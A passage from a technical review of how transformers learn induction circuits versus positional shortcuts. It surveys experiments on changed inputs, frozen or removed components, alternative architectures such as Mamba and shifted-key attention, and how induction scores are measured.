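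The task is to output the right weighted averages of the two tokens, rather than to copy one. Part of the correct weighting depends on the tokens' content, and the rest depends only on their position, for instance 60% for the token itself and 40% for the other. A parameter ω sets the size of the positional part, from 0 (all content) to 1 (all position).

Cui and colleagues find two minima in the loss, meaning two settings of the weights from which no small change reduces it. At the positional minimum, the trained weights align with the positional encodings and not with the content rule, and at the semantic minimum the reverse is true. The positional minimum has the lower loss when the number of training examples divided by d is below a critical value, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above that value. The critical value generally rises with ω, because the content rule is harder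 to detect when it accounts for less of the output.

This calculation covers the loss, not the path that training takes. In experiments, Cui and colleagues reached the semantic minimum by starting from the correct content weights, which a real learner wouldn't know. From random starts, gradient descent could end in either minimum or get stuck in another one. More data therefore makes the content solution better but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

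The positional solution here is also only approximate, unless ω is 1, so with enough data you can tell from the training loss that something is missing. In the trigger task with equal fillers, no amount of data would show this, because the position map is exactly right on every example.

### When one solution slows another down

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) follow training beyond the first step. They prove that, under idealised assumptions about the data and the model, gradient descent on a broad class of induction tasks stays within a small set of interpretable directions if it starts there. Each direction corresponds to one simple operation, such as "attend to the previous position". A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 of these directions, but only four grow appreciably in training. Three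 make up the induction circuit: attending to the previous token, matching on it, and reading out the result. The fourth is a memorised table of which token usually goes with which.

The table forms first and weakens the gradient for the induction circuit, which still forms, but later. Let f_r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and f_v the share of the remaining queries whose answer in the input differs from the usual one. Musat and colleagues prove that once the table is firmly in place, the gradient for induction shrinks to about f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v of its normal size. If both shares are 10%, the gradient shrinks to about 19% of its normal size.

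The theorem is about memory, but the same reasoning may also apply to positional shortcuts. If a shortcut is right on every training sequence and becomes strong enough before induction does, it would leave almost no errors from which to learn induction. The one-step theory can't capture this effect because its training ends before either solution can reduce the loss that the other learns from.

### Three induction circuits in competition

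Even when no shortcut works, training still determines which heads form the circuit. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the previous-token head and the induction head can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained such models, without MLPs, on inputs made of four token pairs followed by the first token of one pair. They gave the tokens new embeddings in every sequence to prevent memorisation, and gave each pair a random positional offset so that position wouldn't reveal the answer.

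After each training step, the researchers removed any change outside seven directions: two for attending to the previous token (in layers 1 and 2), three for matching, and two for reading out the result. Five of these started at zero. The other two, the matching directions for the circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the circuit in layers 2 and 3, each started at a random strength between 0 and 0.6. In each of several thousand runs, the researchers identified the winning circuit by keeping one circuit at a time and checking which gave the lowest loss.

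All three circuits won in some runs, so the same task and architecture can lead to different circuits depending on the initial weights. But the winner wasn't simply the circuit with the strongest start:

| Winning circuit | Initial strengths that favoured it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | strong matching for layers 2 and 3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | strong matching for layers 1 and 2, which isn't part of this circuit |
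| Layers 1 and 2 | strong matching for both layers 1 and 2 and layers 2 and 3 |

Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 can grow together because they share a previous-token head in layer 1. This would explain why the boundary between the starting values that lead to each is gradual. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both. It needs the layer-2 head to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 uses that head for matching, and it uses the layer-3 head differently from the circuit in layers 1 and 3. These conflicts would explain its sharp boundaries with the other two. A strong start for this circuit may still help the one in layers 1 and 2 by holding back the one in layers 1 and 3. The training curves for 12 runs appear to fit this account, though the researchers didn't test it by blocking one circuit and watching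 the others.

Most of the starting weights in this experiment were zero and training could use only seven directions, so the experiment doesn't show how often training would produce each circuit in an ordinary model. It does show that a head's role can't be identified from its layer. The layer-2 head is the induction head in one of these circuits, the previous-token head in another, and unnecessary in the third.

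## Tests on changed inputs

Kawata and colleagues could tell their two solutions apart because the solutions attended to different positions when the fillers were unequal. More generally, researchers can find an input on which the candidate solutions produce different outputs and check which output the model produces. This test doesn't require access to the model's weights or internal activity.

Suppose a model trained only on repeated blocks of four distinct tokens receives A B C D E A. Induction finds the earlier A and predicts B. A fixed-offset head that looks 3 positions back copies from position 3 and predicts C. The two-head form of elimination adds up the first four tokens and subtracts the last three, which leaves B + C − E, so B and C tie.

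Wrong answers are also informative. If the model nearly always outputs C, that is good evidence for the fixed offset, while answers scattered over the vocabulary support neither explanation. Reporting how often the model gives the answer each explanation predicts is therefore better than reporting accuracy alone.

The errors of a fixed-offset head also change predictably with the new period. On a period of 5, it predicts the token after the correct one. On a period of 3, as in A B C A, it copies from the earlier A and repeats the current token. On a period of 2, as in A B A B A, it correctly copies B because 2 divides the training period of 4. Researchers therefore can't detect this shortcut using a test period that divides the training period.

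### Which input separates which solutions

The table below shows what four solutions predict after the same training. Each training sequence was a block of four distinct tokens repeated three times. The last token of each test input is the query. Period inference finds the distance at which the input so far best repeats itself, then copies the token that far before the position being predicted. Induction predicts the token that came right after the most recent earlier copy of the query.

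| Change | Test input | Fixed-offset head | Position map | Period inference | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prefix | X Y A B C D A B | C | X | C | C |
| New period | A B C D E A | C | C | B | B |
| Unequal gaps within the sequence | A B C D E A B F C | A | B | E | D |
| Fresh token combination | K L M N K | L | L | L | L |
| Repeated token within a block | A B A C A B A C A | B | B | B | C |

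The position map in the table always copies from the first block, so adding a prefix breaks it. A different map could make each query position attend to the position 3 places earlier. That map would match a fixed-offset head at every position seen in training, so only inputs longer than the training inputs could distinguish them.

All four solutions pass the fresh-combination test, but a model that has memorised particular sequences fails it. In the last row, induction is the only solution that doesn't continue the pattern, so a model that outputs B there is not simply following the most recent copy of A.

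The row with unequal gaps is the most useful because all four answers differ. The inserted F pushes the second C one position further from the first, so the distance that worked for A and B no longer works for C. Matching still works because it finds each earlier copy separately.

### Varying the period between sequences is not enough

Many experimenters vary the period from one sequence to the next, which defeats a fixed-offset head but not a model that works out the period from the input. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) showed in *Selective Induction Heads* that transformers can learn to do something very similar.

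In their task, each token depends only on the token k positions earlier, where k is the lag. A single table of transition probabilities, shared by all sequences, gives the probability of each token given that earlier token. The lag is constant within a sequence but varies between sequences, for instance among 1, 2 and 3. The model isn't given the lag, so to predict well it must infer the lag and then use the token at that distance.

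D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer transformer without MLPs that does this:

1. The first layer scores each possible lag at every position. Suppose the current token is "ten", and "red", "cup" and "fox" are 1, 2 and 3 positions back. If "ten" follows them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, those are the scores for the three lags at this position.
2. The second layer collects the scores from earlier positions. Several heads read different positions, so that scores for different lags don't get mixed together.
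3. The third layer attends to position i−k+1 for the lag k with the highest total. The output layer then looks up which token is likely to come next.

With a period of k, an induction head would attend to the same position, i−k+1. But this model selects it by comparing lags over the whole sequence, without searching for an earlier copy of the current token.

Ordinary three-layer transformers trained on sequences of 128 tokens performed as well as the construction, and their attention in the first and third layers looked nearly identical to the construction's. D'Angelo and colleagues also tried two-layer models with four combinations of heads, and none solved the task.

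The paper's assumptions exclude repeated blocks, the extreme case in which every token is always followed by itself k positions later. So the experiment shows that transformers can learn to select a lag, but not that they do so on ordinary induction tasks. The failure of two-layer models is also only weak evidence that such models don't select a lag on repeated blocks, because one exact repeat provides much more evidence about the lag than one probable transition does.

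Varying the gaps within each sequence removes the problem, since there is no longer a single distance to infer. Testing on a period absent from training is also useful. The third layer of the construction can attend only at the lags it was built for, so a model of this kind trained on periods 4, 6 and 8 should fail on 5 and 7, while a model that uses induction should still succeed.

### How benchmark designers met the problem

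Researchers who design alternatives to attention encountered positional shortcuts early, because some of their models can do little besides use them. A convolution combines each position with earlier ones using weights that depend only on distance. If nearly all the weight is at one distance, the convolution does the same thing as a fixed-offset head.

In the standard copying task, a model reads some tokens and must output them after a constant delay. Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that a convolution of the right length can solve this by keeping track of time, regardless of what the tokens are. They used a version called selective copying, which scatters 16 data tokens at random among noise tokens in a sequence of 4,096. The model must output the data tokens in order, and the distance from each one to its place in the output varies.

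The researchers tested two-layer models built from S4, a layer equivalent to a fixed convolution, and from S6, a version whose parameters depend on the current token. They also tried both layers in architectures with gates, which multiply one set of activations by another at the same position.

| Architecture | With S4 | With S6 |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 (gated) | 57.0% | 99.7% |
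| Mamba (gated) | 56.4% | 99.8% |

Gates helped S4 considerably but didn't make up for its fixed distances. Gu and Dao explain that gates can't change the spacing between tokens because each gate acts within one position.

Selective copying still doesn't test induction, because the model never has to match a token with an earlier copy of itself. It only has to tell data from noise and keep the data in order. Randomising the positions rules out a solution based only on timing, but it doesn't show what kind of content the model uses. Much the same is true of the trigger tasks with a single trigger.

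Recall tasks do require matching, but the usual one did not reveal that gated convolutions do worse than attention at recall in real text. In that task, the model sees a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must give its value. Gated convolutions solve this perfectly at most lengths. But in *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on the Pile, a large collection of text, and the ones with attention predicted better. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text and not very common in training. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

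The older test didn't reveal this gap because each input contained only one query, always at the same position, and the vocabulary was usually under 50 tokens. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced it with a test in which each input contains queries for several keys, at varying positions, and the vocabulary is 8,192 tokens. Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved it at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only when their width was at least as large as the sequence length.

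The new test changes the number of queries, their positions and the vocabulary together, so comparing it with the old one doesn't show how much each change matters. The theory suggests that distance is important. For convolutions whose filters can adapt to the input, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues give a solution with a constant number of layers, but its size grows with the number of different distances between a query and its match. They think trained gated convolutions learn approximate solutions that cover only some distances. A test that uses only two or three distances could miss this weakness.

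A high score on the harder test is good evidence that a model compares tokens, but it can't show how the model compares them. Pointer arithmetic, matching after local mixing and an ordinary induction circuit all give the same answers. Mamba, for example, passes recall tests without any attention heads, and researchers can trace how it does this by intervening on its activity.

### Failure doesn't prove a shortcut

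A model that fails on changed inputs may still have an induction circuit, because the change itself could have stopped the circuit from working.

Researchers most often change the inputs by making them longer. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on an induction task with 256 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on sequences of other lengths. Three of the models used attention, each with a different positional encoding. One of these encodings was xPos, which was designed for inputs longer than those in training.

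| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, absolute positions | 100% | 58.6% | 26.6% | 18.8% |
| Attention, rotary positions | 100% | 83.6% | 31.3% | 18.4% |
| Attention, xPos | 100% | 99.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |
| Mamba | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No attention model generalised beyond twice its training length, while Mamba still scored perfectly at about a million tokens. One would expect these results whether the attention models had learned positional shortcuts or induction circuits whose heads stop working at unfamiliar positions or distances, so the scores alone can't show which they learned.

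A circuit can even fail at positions within its training range. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and checked whether the first layer had learned to link each position to the one before it. With absolute encodings, most of these links were missing between positions 128 and 256. According to the theory behind the experiment, this happens because the strength of the link at position t, after one step of training, is roughly proportional to 1/t multiplied by the probability that the first trigger token comes at position t−1. Both factors are smaller at late positions, the second because a trigger has usually appeared well before then.

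Such a model passes most tests at its training length. It should fail when the trigger first appears after position 128, even though it has a working induction circuit for earlier positions. A random prefix longer than 128 tokens would cause this failure, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model uses a position map.

Models with relative encodings kept the links at all positions, but they can fail on tokens that never occurred in training. In the simplified relative encoding used in that work, the model learns to look one position back separately for each token in its vocabulary, so the previous-token head doesn't respond to an unseen token, and induction fails. Models with absolute encodings don't have this problem because their links connect positions regardless of the tokens, but unfamiliar positions can break their circuit. Both circuits match tokens correctly under ordinary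 conditions.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity about why a model failed by changing one property at a time and keeping everything else familiar. Kawata and colleagues did this when they used unequal fillers but only total lengths that could occur in training. If a model fails on a new period at length 512, researchers should also test it on an old period at the same length. If it fails on both, the length is probably the cause.

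Researchers can also look at the wrong answers. A shortcut makes specific errors, such as predicting C instead of B after A B C D E A, while an induction circuit that has lost its previous-token head should not particularly favor C. This test isn't conclusive either, since a model may contain both a shortcut and a weak induction circuit, and the shortcut may determine the output only when the circuit fails.

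### When matching is ambiguous

Repeated tokens cause a third kind of failure. The circuit works correctly, but the query token appears several times earlier in the input, followed by different tokens.

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, analyse which retrieval and copying tasks transformers should be able to extend to longer inputs. They use C-RASP[pos], a small programming language that describes computations transformers can perform. If a task has a program in this language, transformers with absolute or no positional encodings provably extend it to longer inputs, under an idealised model of training. Earlier experiments suggest that transformers usually fail to extend tasks that have no such program.

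| Task | Program exists? |
|---|---|
| Find the token after the only earlier copy | yes |
| Find the token after the first of several copies | yes |
| Find the token after the last of several copies | no |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | yes |
| Copy a string with repeated tokens | no |

Sanford and colleagues define the induction task as predicting the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. If tokens can recur freely, the task has no program, and a transformer may well fail on longer inputs whatever circuit it has learned. A fair length test should therefore use tokens that have only one earlier copy.

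Veitsman and colleagues also asked large language models to copy randomised placeholder text of about 500 tokens. They marked a token as ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the text. When a copy went wrong, the error usually began at an ambiguous token. Errors that cluster at ambiguous tokens suggest that a model is matching tokens, as in induction, because copying by position would not be expected to produce more errors there.

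In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the copying of binary strings and distinguish two methods. A position-based copier produces the k-th output token by finding the k-th input token. A context-based copier looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies the token that followed, as induction does using only the last token. Because binary strings contain only two different tokens, almost every such match is ambiguous.

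The position-based method is difficult because the distance back to the source depends on the length of the string. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can't copy every binary string of up to five tokens if its positional encoding depends only on relative distance. A two-layer transformer with rotary encodings can copy all of them.

Small models trained on uniformly random strings of up to 100 tokens copied other random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings where one symbol was much more common. Such strings contain more repeated stretches, so the failure suggests that the models had learned to match contexts. Training on unbalanced strings fixed this for lengths seen in training but not for longer strings. In a two-layer model trained this way, Wen and colleagues found signs of both methods. When the model miscopied one string, its last layer attended to the correct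 positions and also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

They saw a similar effect in three frontier language models. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 binary tokens until it filled 1,000 positions, then flipped some tokens at random. The models copied the whole string exactly less often when the flips disturbed fewer blocks. Periodic input, which researchers normally use to find induction heads, was the hardest to copy here because a short context that occurs hundreds of times doesn't identify a single position.

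Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, test the extreme case, strings of one repeated letter. Every source position then gives the right letter, so the only difficulty is stopping at the right length. They trained six-layer transformers with five standard ways of handling position on strings of up to 2,000 letters. When the single-letter strings were close to 2,000 letters long, each type of model copied fewer than 26% of them exactly, on average.

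They also built a two-layer model that copies by position. Four heads in its first layer can record each token's distance from the last delimiter, only as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The second layer can attend to the source token whose remainders are one step further on. Since 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005, two distances have the same four remainders only if they differ by a multiple of 5,005.

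After training on the same lengths, this model had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 2,000 letters and averaged at least 98% between 2,008 and 5,000. This held for random strings, strings with long runs and single-letter strings. Accuracy on the first two kinds dropped sharply just past 5,005 letters. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned to use the remainders.

A model can handle new strings, heavy repetition and inputs 2.5 times longer than any it trained on, apparently without matching tokens. The length test revealed the model's method only because the researchers knew where to expect the failure. If they had stopped at 4,000 letters, the model would have seemed to copy at any length. Strings of one repeated letter would also have done little to expose the failure past 5,005, because a model that confuses two positions still finds the same letter in both.

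Unequal gaps would also test this model more directly. Suppose an experimenter inserts an extra letter partway through the copy and lets the model continue. A copier that counts from the delimiter should skip one source letter and stay one letter ahead from then on. A copier that matches contexts should return to the correct position in the source within a few tokens, provided the surrounding letters occur only once in the source.

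## Experiments that freeze, remove or replace parts of the model

Changing a model's inputs can show which rule it follows, but not which of its parts carry out that rule. To find out what a part contributes, researchers can train a model from scratch without it and see whether the model still learns the task. They can also make a milder change by freezing the part at its random starting values, so that it still affects the output but training can't adapt it.

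### Four versions of one transformer

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared four versions of a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama:

- The standard version trains all its weights.
- In the version with frozen queries and keys, the matrices that produce the queries and keys keep their random starting values.
- In the version with frozen MLPs, the MLP weights keep their starting values and attention trains normally.
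- The version with fixed random mixing has no queries or keys. Random numbers, drawn once before training, determine how much each position takes from every other position, whatever the tokens are.

They tested all four on two tasks. In the retrieval task, the input lists 1 to 30 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must give that key's value. In the k-hop task, the model repeats the induction step up to 16 times.

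| Version | k-hop induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.99% | 100% |
| Frozen queries and keys | 96.73% | 97.01% |
| Frozen MLPs | 99.89% | 100% |
| Fixed random mixing | 48.58% | 11.24% |

Fixed mixing can work when the tokens that belong together are always at the same positions. The same design scored 100% on adding ten-digit numbers, where the digits meet this condition, and it should also be able to pass an induction task with a fixed period.

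### The right baselines

On the retrieval task, a model that picks a value at random from a list of m pairs is right about once in m tries. Averaged over lists of 1 to 30 pairs, it would score about 13%, and a model that always names the most common value in the list would score a little over 16%. An accuracy of 11.24% is therefore no evidence of retrieval. But it is well above the 0.8% expected from guessing among all 127 possible values, so the model uses some information about the list's contents.

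The lists probably had no repeated keys, although Dong and colleagues describe the keys as independent random draws. With independent draws, some lists would contain the same key twice with different values. No model could then average more than about 95%, but three versions scored higher.

The baseline for the k-hop task is harder to work out. Dong and colleagues followed the set-up in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), which uses four symbols, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. But no symbol ever appears twice in a row, which makes some guesses much better than others.

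Suppose the current symbol is A and the one before it is B. On the one-hop task, the answer is whatever followed the most recent earlier A. A third of the time, the symbol just before B is A, so the answer is B. In the remaining cases, the most recent earlier A may still have been followed by another B. Overall, the probability that the answer is B is exactly one half in a long sequence. A fixed-offset head that always copies the previous symbol therefore scores 50% on one hop without comparing any tokens.

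With zero hops, the model only has to repeat the current symbol. With two hops, repeating it is right half the time. With more hops, the accuracy of the best guess from the last two symbols falls towards 25%. On a test with equal numbers of examples for each hop count from 0 to 16, this guessing strategy scores about 34%.

Some positions have no answer because the chain of hops runs past the start of the input. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* leaves these positions out of the score. They make up about a quarter of the total, and a model can predict many of them from the position and the number of hops. If Dong and colleagues counted them, the baseline would be about 50%. The fixed-mixing model's 48.58% could therefore come from guessing alone, so it does not show that the model half learned the task.

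### How frozen queries and keys can still match tokens

The attention pattern can still change during training when the query and key matrices are frozen. If we ignore the rotary position encoding, the attention score between positions i and j is hᵢᵀBhⱼ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and B combines the query and key matrices. Freezing those matrices fixes B, but training can still change the vectors.

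In the "fox cup red ten fox cup" example, let e be the embedding of "cup". The second layer needs a high score between position 6, which contains e, and position 3, which contains what the first layer wrote about the preceding "cup". The first layer's value and output matrices are trainable, so they can learn to write Bᵀe at position 3. The score is then eᵀBBᵀe, the squared length of Bᵀe. For a different predecessor with embedding f, the score is the dot product of Bᵀe and Bᵀf, which is usually much smaller. The model can therefore match tokens by learning to write the predecessor in a form that gives a high score with the frozen matrices.

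Dong and colleagues show how a two-layer model with frozen queries and keys attends to tokens in one retrieval input. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it, and in the second, the query token attends to the correct value. This looks like an induction circuit, but one example is limited evidence. They also prove that one layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous rule that doesn't depend on later tokens, given enough heads and a trainable MLP.

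Bietti and colleagues froze the opposite side of the match by using a simplified model in which the first head's value and output matrices are random and fixed. These matrices always write the predecessor in the same arbitrary form, and training adjusts the second head's key matrix to detect that form. Induction heads also formed in this model, so training can produce the match by adapting either the matrices that write the predecessor or those that read it.

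With fixed mixing, neither is possible. The weight from position 6 to position 3 is the same for every input, so changing "cup" to "fox" at position 2 can't redirect attention. Only the MLPs could compare tokens, and they would have to do it from a blend of the whole input. Dong and colleagues found that training on 40,000 sequences didn't produce such a solution. They don't prove that none exists, and a large enough MLP might manage it.

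### Models with frozen or missing MLPs

The version with frozen MLPs shows that a model can learn these tasks without training its MLPs. Removing the MLPs is a stronger test, because even a random MLP combines features in non-linear ways that later attention layers can use. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* removes the MLPs for a retrieval-like task, using two attention layers with one head each, and reports that MLPs are "neither necessary nor useful" for it.

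This agrees with what MLPs tend to learn when they are present. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2025) trained models on data where some predictions depend on the input and others on general patterns. The MLPs tended to learn which token usually follows which, while attention learned to use the input.

### Freezing layers for part of training

Bietti and colleagues also used freezing to find the order in which a model learns the parts of the circuit. They removed the MLP from their two-layer model and trained it only on predictions that require induction. In each run they froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps and then trained everything.

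When only the second head's output matrix was trained, the attention weights stayed close to uniform, so the model's output depended on which tokens had appeared and how often, but not on their order. Bietti and colleagues compare this to a bag-of-words model, which represents a text by its word counts. Accuracy was poor, but the output matrix still learned to raise the logit of each token it received, much like the crude copying rule in Kawata and colleagues' theory.

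The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix could train too, so the order of learning also matches that theory.

The second head's matching also formed more easily with the first head frozen than the first head's pattern did with the second head frozen. While the first head still attends evenly, each position receives an average of all the tokens so far. That average includes the preceding token, so it carries weak information about which token came before, and this is enough for matching to begin.

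A model at the bag-of-words stage would pass a check for copying, since its output matrix already raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Evidence that a head copies therefore doesn't show that it also matches the current token to an earlier occurrence.

### Building the first half of the circuit into the model

The previous-token head is easier to replace than the induction head because it does the same thing on every input. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a test in two-layer attention-only models. Researchers replaced the attention of a previous-token head with a rule that always attends exactly one position back. This recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost when they ablated the head. For the induction head, a simple rule based on matching single tokens recovered about 65%, and adding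 matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

Architectures with local mixing build in the first half of the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues used "smeared keys", which mix each key with the previous position's key in a proportion set by one trainable number per head. With this change, one-layer models gained in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

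Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, let the model mix neighbouring values as well as neighbouring keys. If k and v are the ordinary keys and values, the new ones at position j are

- key: α₁kⱼ + α₂kⱼ₋₁
- value: β₁vⱼ + β₂vⱼ₋₁

where the four coefficients are trainable. A head performs induction when α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. In the example, position 3 then has the key of "cup" and the value of "red". The query "cup" at position 6 matches that key, and the head copies "red", all within one layer.

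The causal mask lets information move only from earlier positions to later ones. This rules out the alternative of leaving the keys alone and giving position 2, where the earlier "cup" is, the value of the token after it.

Xu and colleagues tested the design on random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000, in which a repeated token always had the same successor. A one-layer model with shifted keys and values learned the task perfectly and much faster than a standard two-layer model, while a standard one-layer model performed poorly. The shift coefficients start at random values, so some heads are already close to the induction setting before training.

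The shifted model also had an advantage when vectors were only 8 numbers wide. In a standard transformer, the vector at position 3 must hold both "red" and "preceded by cup". With shifted keys, it only has to hold "red", because the key takes "cup" directly from position 2.

Local mixing doesn't rule out positional shortcuts. Xu and colleagues note that if every training sequence has the form A B A, the model can succeed by copying the previous token, but will then fail on A B C A.

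Sanford and colleagues' lower bound for one-layer transformers doesn't cover these models, because the proof needs Alice to compute her part of the attention sums from her own tokens. With shifted keys, the key at one of her positions depends on the token before it, which belongs to Bob.

*On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) adds short convolutions to the queries, keys and values, and proves that one layer can then solve copying and associative recall, which is essentially Dong and colleagues' retrieval task. In the paper's recall experiments, only this architecture generalized to longer inputs, even though the competing models had two layers.

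Mamba replaces both halves of the circuit. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, describe how a simplified one-layer version does recall:

1. A short convolution joins each token to the one before it. Position 3 becomes the pair "cup, red".
2. The state-space part, a running memory of fixed size, adds each pair to its memory, with "cup" as the label and "red" as the content.
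3. When the current token is "cup", the model compares it with every label in memory and outputs a sum of the contents, each weighted by how well its label matches.

Except for the missing softmax, this is the calculation an induction head performs. When Koren and colleagues translated a trained model's memory back into vocabulary terms, they found roughly a table of the input's keys and values. Memory size is the limitation, since it must grow in proportion to the number of pairs and the logarithm of the vocabulary size for recall to stay reliable.

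| Design | What supplies the predecessor | What matches and copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | previous-token head | induction head in a later layer |
| Smeared keys | mixing with the previous key | attention head in the same layer |
| Shifted keys and values | mixing with the previous key | attention head in the same layer |
| Convolution-augmented transformer | short convolution | attention head in the same layer |
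| Mamba | short convolution | state-space part |

All these models can reasonably be said to perform induction, since they find an earlier copy of the current token and output what followed it. In the designs with attention, the matching head also meets the behavioural definition of an induction head. But none of the models needs a previous-token head, so success on the task is not evidence of a two-head induction circuit. Before inferring a circuit from a model's depth and score, researchers should check whether the architecture has local mixing.

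### What an MLP can do with the whole input

Some MLPs can learn from examples in their input without attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, gave an MLP the entire input at once. In one task, which is similar to retrieval, the model receives eight labelled points from a few clusters, then a new point from one of those clusters, and must output that cluster's label. With enough training compute, the MLP did about as well as a transformer. With enough variety in the training data, it also handled clusters that weren't in that data.

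During training, the MLPs' loss levelled off for a while at the value expected from guessing between the two labels in the input. They had apparently learned which labels were possible before they learned to match, much as Bietti and colleagues' model learned to copy before it learned where to attend.

The MLPs did worse on a regression task, where the model must infer a linear rule from example inputs and outputs, and failed completely with more than 26 examples. The MLP-Mixer, which alternates between MLPs applied across positions and MLPs applied across features, had no such limit.

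An MLP that receives all the positions can compare any two of them, but an MLP inside a transformer receives the vector at only one position, so these results don't mean that a transformer's MLPs could do induction by themselves. Dong and colleagues' model with fixed mixing is an intermediate case. Each of its MLPs receives a blend of the whole input, and the model failed at retrieval.

### MLPs inside induction-like circuits

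A model that can manage without trained MLPs may still use them when it has them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a standard two-layer transformer on sequences from many different Markov chains. There were ten possible tokens, and each chain had its own table giving the probabilities of the next token based on the current one. To predict well on a new chain, the model has to find earlier copies of the current token and average over what followed them, which is a statistical form of induction.

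Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, as in an ordinary induction circuit. But the second layer's queries, keys and values came mainly from the first layer's MLP. The researchers point out that an induction head doesn't need this MLP, and their simplified model without MLPs learned the same method.

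Elhage and colleagues could find the matching term by multiplying weight matrices because their models had no non-linear MLP between the two heads. In Gibson and colleagues' model, that multiplication would miss most of the signal. Removing the MLP would probably also lower accuracy sharply, even though the second head does the matching. The drop would show that this model depends on its MLP, not that induction requires one.

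When the training data came from fewer than about 94 chains, the model learned to recognise those chains instead, and its MLPs became essential. The first layer still attended to the previous token, and the first MLP turned each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector. The second layer averaged these vectors over the whole input without looking for a match, and the second MLP used the average to identify the chain and predict the next token. This model had a previous-token head but no induction head, so finding a previous-token head is not evidence of an induction head.

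The MLP has to process each pair before the averaging. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for each token, the average would contain only the token frequencies, not which token followed which.

Gibson and colleagues also show that a minimal model of this kind can generalise to new chains under certain conditions. The average can then serve as a table of how often each pair has occurred, and the last MLP looks up the row for the current token. Such a model would pass a test on new sequences even though none of its heads attends to the right place. The approach is most practical with a small vocabulary, because the number of possible pairs is the square of the vocabulary size, which is 100 for ten tokens and 64 million for Xu and colleagues' 8,000.

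## What attention patterns show and what they miss

An attention head gives every earlier position a weight, so researchers can use the weights from an ordinary run of the model to check whether a head attends where an induction head should. The weights show where the head attends on a given input, but not why it attends there or how much the model depends on it.

### The induction score

Let A(i, j) be a head's attention weight from query position i to position j. On a repeated block of length P, the head's induction score is

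S = (1/N) Σ A(i, i − P + 1),

where the sum runs over the N query positions after the first block. A head that always puts all its attention on the right position scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores slightly above 0. On two blocks of eight tokens it gets about 0.08, so low scores on short inputs mean little.

Olsson and colleagues call their version the prefix-matching score. They draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, write the sequence four times in a row, and put a start token in front. They average the attention weights from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies, then average over 10 such inputs. The tokens are random, as in the definition, so guessing plausible continuations gives no advantage. Without the start token, some heads that matched prefixes in real text scored anomalously low.

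With four copies, each token in the last block has three earlier matches, and induction heads differ in which they prefer. Saanum (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in the input of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In one layer, one induction head preferred the latest earlier copy, another preferred the first, and a third divided its attention about equally. The formula above counts only the latest match, while Olsson and colleagues average over all of them. On four copies, heads that put all their attention on correct matches would score as follows:

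| Matches the head attends to | Latest match only | Average over all matches |
|---|---|---|
| The latest | 1 | 0.5 |
| All equally | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| The first | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count matches in the same way. Summing the weights on all the matches for each query, then averaging over queries, would give all three heads a score of 1.

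### Whether the head copies

A head can attend to the right token without raising that token's logit, so Olsson and colleagues test copying separately. They run the model on a sequence of 25 random tokens that appears only once, and compute the head's direct effect on every logit. They subtract the mean effect, keep only the increases, and calculate the share of the total increase that goes to the attended token. They then rescale this share to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's logit.

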